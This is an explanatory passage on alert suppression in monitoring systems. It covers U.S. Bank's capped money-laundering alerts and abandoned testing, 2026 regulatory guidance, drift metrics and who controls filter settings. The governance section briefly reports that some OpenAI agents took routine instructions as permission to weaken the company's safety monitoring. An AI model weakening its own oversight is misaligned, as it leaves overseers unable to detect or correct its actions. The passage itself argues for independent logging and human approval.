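American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. U.S. Bank used software called SearchSpace to find transactions worth investigating. In a February 2018 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank's parent company accepted a detailed statement of what went wrong.

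One part of the software scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer. The bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, and cut the number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. Another part applied 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most. A fixed quota produces the same number of alerts even if suspicious activity doubles.

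The limits depended increasingly on how many investigators the bank had. In 2012, it had 32 investigators for more than $340 billion in assets. In June 2013, its software flagged wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers (possibly including duplicates), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

From at least 2007, the bank also had investigators review a small sample of alerts that fell just below the limits. By October 2009, they had reviewed 47, and 17 had led to a report to the Treasury. An internal memo gave this rate as 26 per cent, but 17 out of 47 is 36 per cent. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate was probably at least 24 per cent. Real cases were so common just below the limits that the bank did not need 57,000 checks.

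The officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that the bank needed to investigate more alerts. After a second memo in April 2010, the bank hired two more investigators. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that, over the previous year, between 30 and 80 per cent of the tested alerts had led to reports, depending on the rule.

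The bank stopped the tests in April 2012. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers involved would eventually rise above the limits and get a review anyway. The employee who proposed this explanation admitted that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept revealing a problem that it was not providing the staff to fix.

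Later that year, a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the fixed monthly quota. The bank replaced it with score cut-offs that it set to produce about 500 alerts a month, so the number hardly changed. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014.

The bank also suppressed repeat alerts, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. Once one of the software's rules had produced an alert about an account, the account could not set off another for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A 2013 review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Suppressing repeats can save work, but a safer rule would let an alert through if the amounts grew or a different kind of activity appeared.

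The bank later re-examined some of its old transactions under a regulator's order. The reviews produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million, to alert suppression. The others came from gaps in how the bank monitored money transfers and high-risk customers. Each review covered only a limited period, so the full number of missed reports was probably higher, though a report records only a suspicion, not a proven crime.

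Only about 9 per cent of the additional alerts led to reports, far below the rate in the earlier tests. Some of these alerts came from the other gaps, but the lower rate is also consistent with the bank having tested alerts just below a limit. Those are the most suspicious of the alerts a limit excludes, so the bank could not have assumed that half of everything it ignored deserved a report.

The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, including $75 million to the bank's main regulator, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The bank owed FinCEN another $70 million. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) gives a total of $613 million across four agencies. The penalties also covered other failures, such as the bank's delay in reporting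 a customer who ran an illegal lending business, so they do not show what the alert caps alone cost. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

The testing had worked, but it failed to protect the bank because managers could ignore the results and then end the tests. A team can make this harder by deciding in advance which result will force it to loosen the cut-off or add staff, and by leaving the decision to stop testing to someone outside the team.

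### What bank supervisors now expect

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, replaced a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, monitoring the model as conditions change, and having independent experts challenge it. Those experts should have enough influence to get the model changed, which the staff who wanted to lower U.S. Bank's limits lacked.

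The guidance has large gaps for automated alert closing. It does not cover generative or agentic AI, including language-model agents that investigate and close alerts. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which could include a simple cap on alerts. The Federal Reserve says a bank should still have suitable controls for such systems, but regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

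Draft guidelines from June 2026 by AMLA, the European Union's anti-money-laundering authority, address automated closing more directly. Under the draft, firms should close alerts automatically only if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity or other important risk, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026). The principles apply to financial firms and other businesses with monitoring duties, according to AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026). AMLA planned to publish the final version in the last quarter of 2026.

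This condition does not protect against the filter's errors, because an alert that the filter wrongly classifies as harmless will still meet it. Other parts of the draft offer more useful protection. CMS reports that firms should regularly test their monitoring, using evidence such as past suspicious activity reports, and document how they validate any major change to it.

Human approval at the end of the process does not find wrongly hidden alerts. In *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, the Dutch Banking Association stresses that analysts, not automated systems, currently decide whether to file a report. But a diagram in the paper places "noise reduction" and triage models before case handling, so analysts can't decide to report a case that a model has already removed.

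The association also warns that no label is ideal for training or testing these models. A bank can use an analyst's escalation, a report to the authorities or the closure of a customer's account, but a more serious outcome is not necessarily a more accurate label. A team that measures missed alerts should therefore say which outcome it counted.

### What to watch over time

A filter that passes its first tests can get worse later. One common measure of its performance is how often it agrees with human reviewers, but when real alerts are rare, even a filter that closed every alert would score well.

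Overall agreement can also rise while one category fails. In this invented example, reviewers check 1,000 alerts each month, including some that the filter closed and some that it passed:

| Type of alert | Checked each month | Agreement in May | Agreement in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk email | 900 | 882 (98%) | 894 (99.3%) |
| Unusual login | 80 | 76 (95%) | 76 (95%) |
| New administrator account | 20 | 18 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
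| All alerts | 1,000 | 976 (97.6%) | 978 (97.8%) |

A manager who watches only the bottom row would think that the filter had improved slightly. The team should track agreement for each alert type, and separately count the alerts that the filter closed but a person would have escalated. Each dangerous type needs enough checks of its own, because one or two disagreements among 20 alerts could easily be due to chance.

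A model update can cause this kind of sudden change. If the filter closed 60 per cent of administrator alerts on Monday, was updated on Tuesday and closed 95 per cent on Wednesday, the team should review the additional closures before relying on the new version. Recording the model version with every verdict makes the cause easier to find, especially when an outside supplier updates the model. Gradual drift is harder to spot. If the closure rate rises by one percentage point a month, each month looks normal beside the last, so the team should also compare the current rate with the rate when it approved the filter.

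Lists of exceptions tend to grow because adding one stops an annoyance immediately, while removing one brings no obvious benefit. A team should record how many alerts each exception closes. An exception that usually closes ten alerts a day and suddenly closes 400 may be hiding a new problem, while one that has closed nothing for months may no longer be needed.

A suppression can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone, as the block on altitude warnings at Guam did. Each suppression should have an owner, a stated reason and an expiry date. One way to check whether the reason still applies is to have the system record the alerts that operators would have received without the suppression, and have someone review a sample.

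### Who should control the settings?

Operators need to silence faulty alarms quickly, so requiring committee approval for every change would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to let them suppress a single alert for a few hours and require a second person to approve anything longer or broader. For safety-critical alerts, even a short suppression might need approval.

The second person should not be responsible for keeping the workload down. At U.S. Bank, the people who ran the monitoring also had to keep it within what the available staff could handle. The employee who managed the bank's software, SearchSpace, also wrote its validation and asked a colleague to sign it, while assuring the colleague that this did not amount to validating anything. The Federal Reserve recommends making responsibilities clear and addressing conflicts of interest between those who develop a model and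 those who validate it. If a small company has nobody suitable, an outside reviewer could check the changes every month.

Automated agents should not be able to change their own suppression settings or stop the checks on their work. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent can propose an exception, but a person should check which past alerts the exception would have closed before approving it.

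Plant standards already call for records of shelving, and other triage systems need similar records. For each change, the log should show the old and new settings, who made and approved the change, the reason and the expiry date. It should also cover changes to cut-offs, model versions and the testing programme, because any of these changes can hide alerts or make hidden ones harder to find. The log should be in a separate system, where the people and agents who can change the settings cannot edit or delete entries. Someone also has to read the log, so large changes should go directly to a reviewer through a channel the filter does not control.
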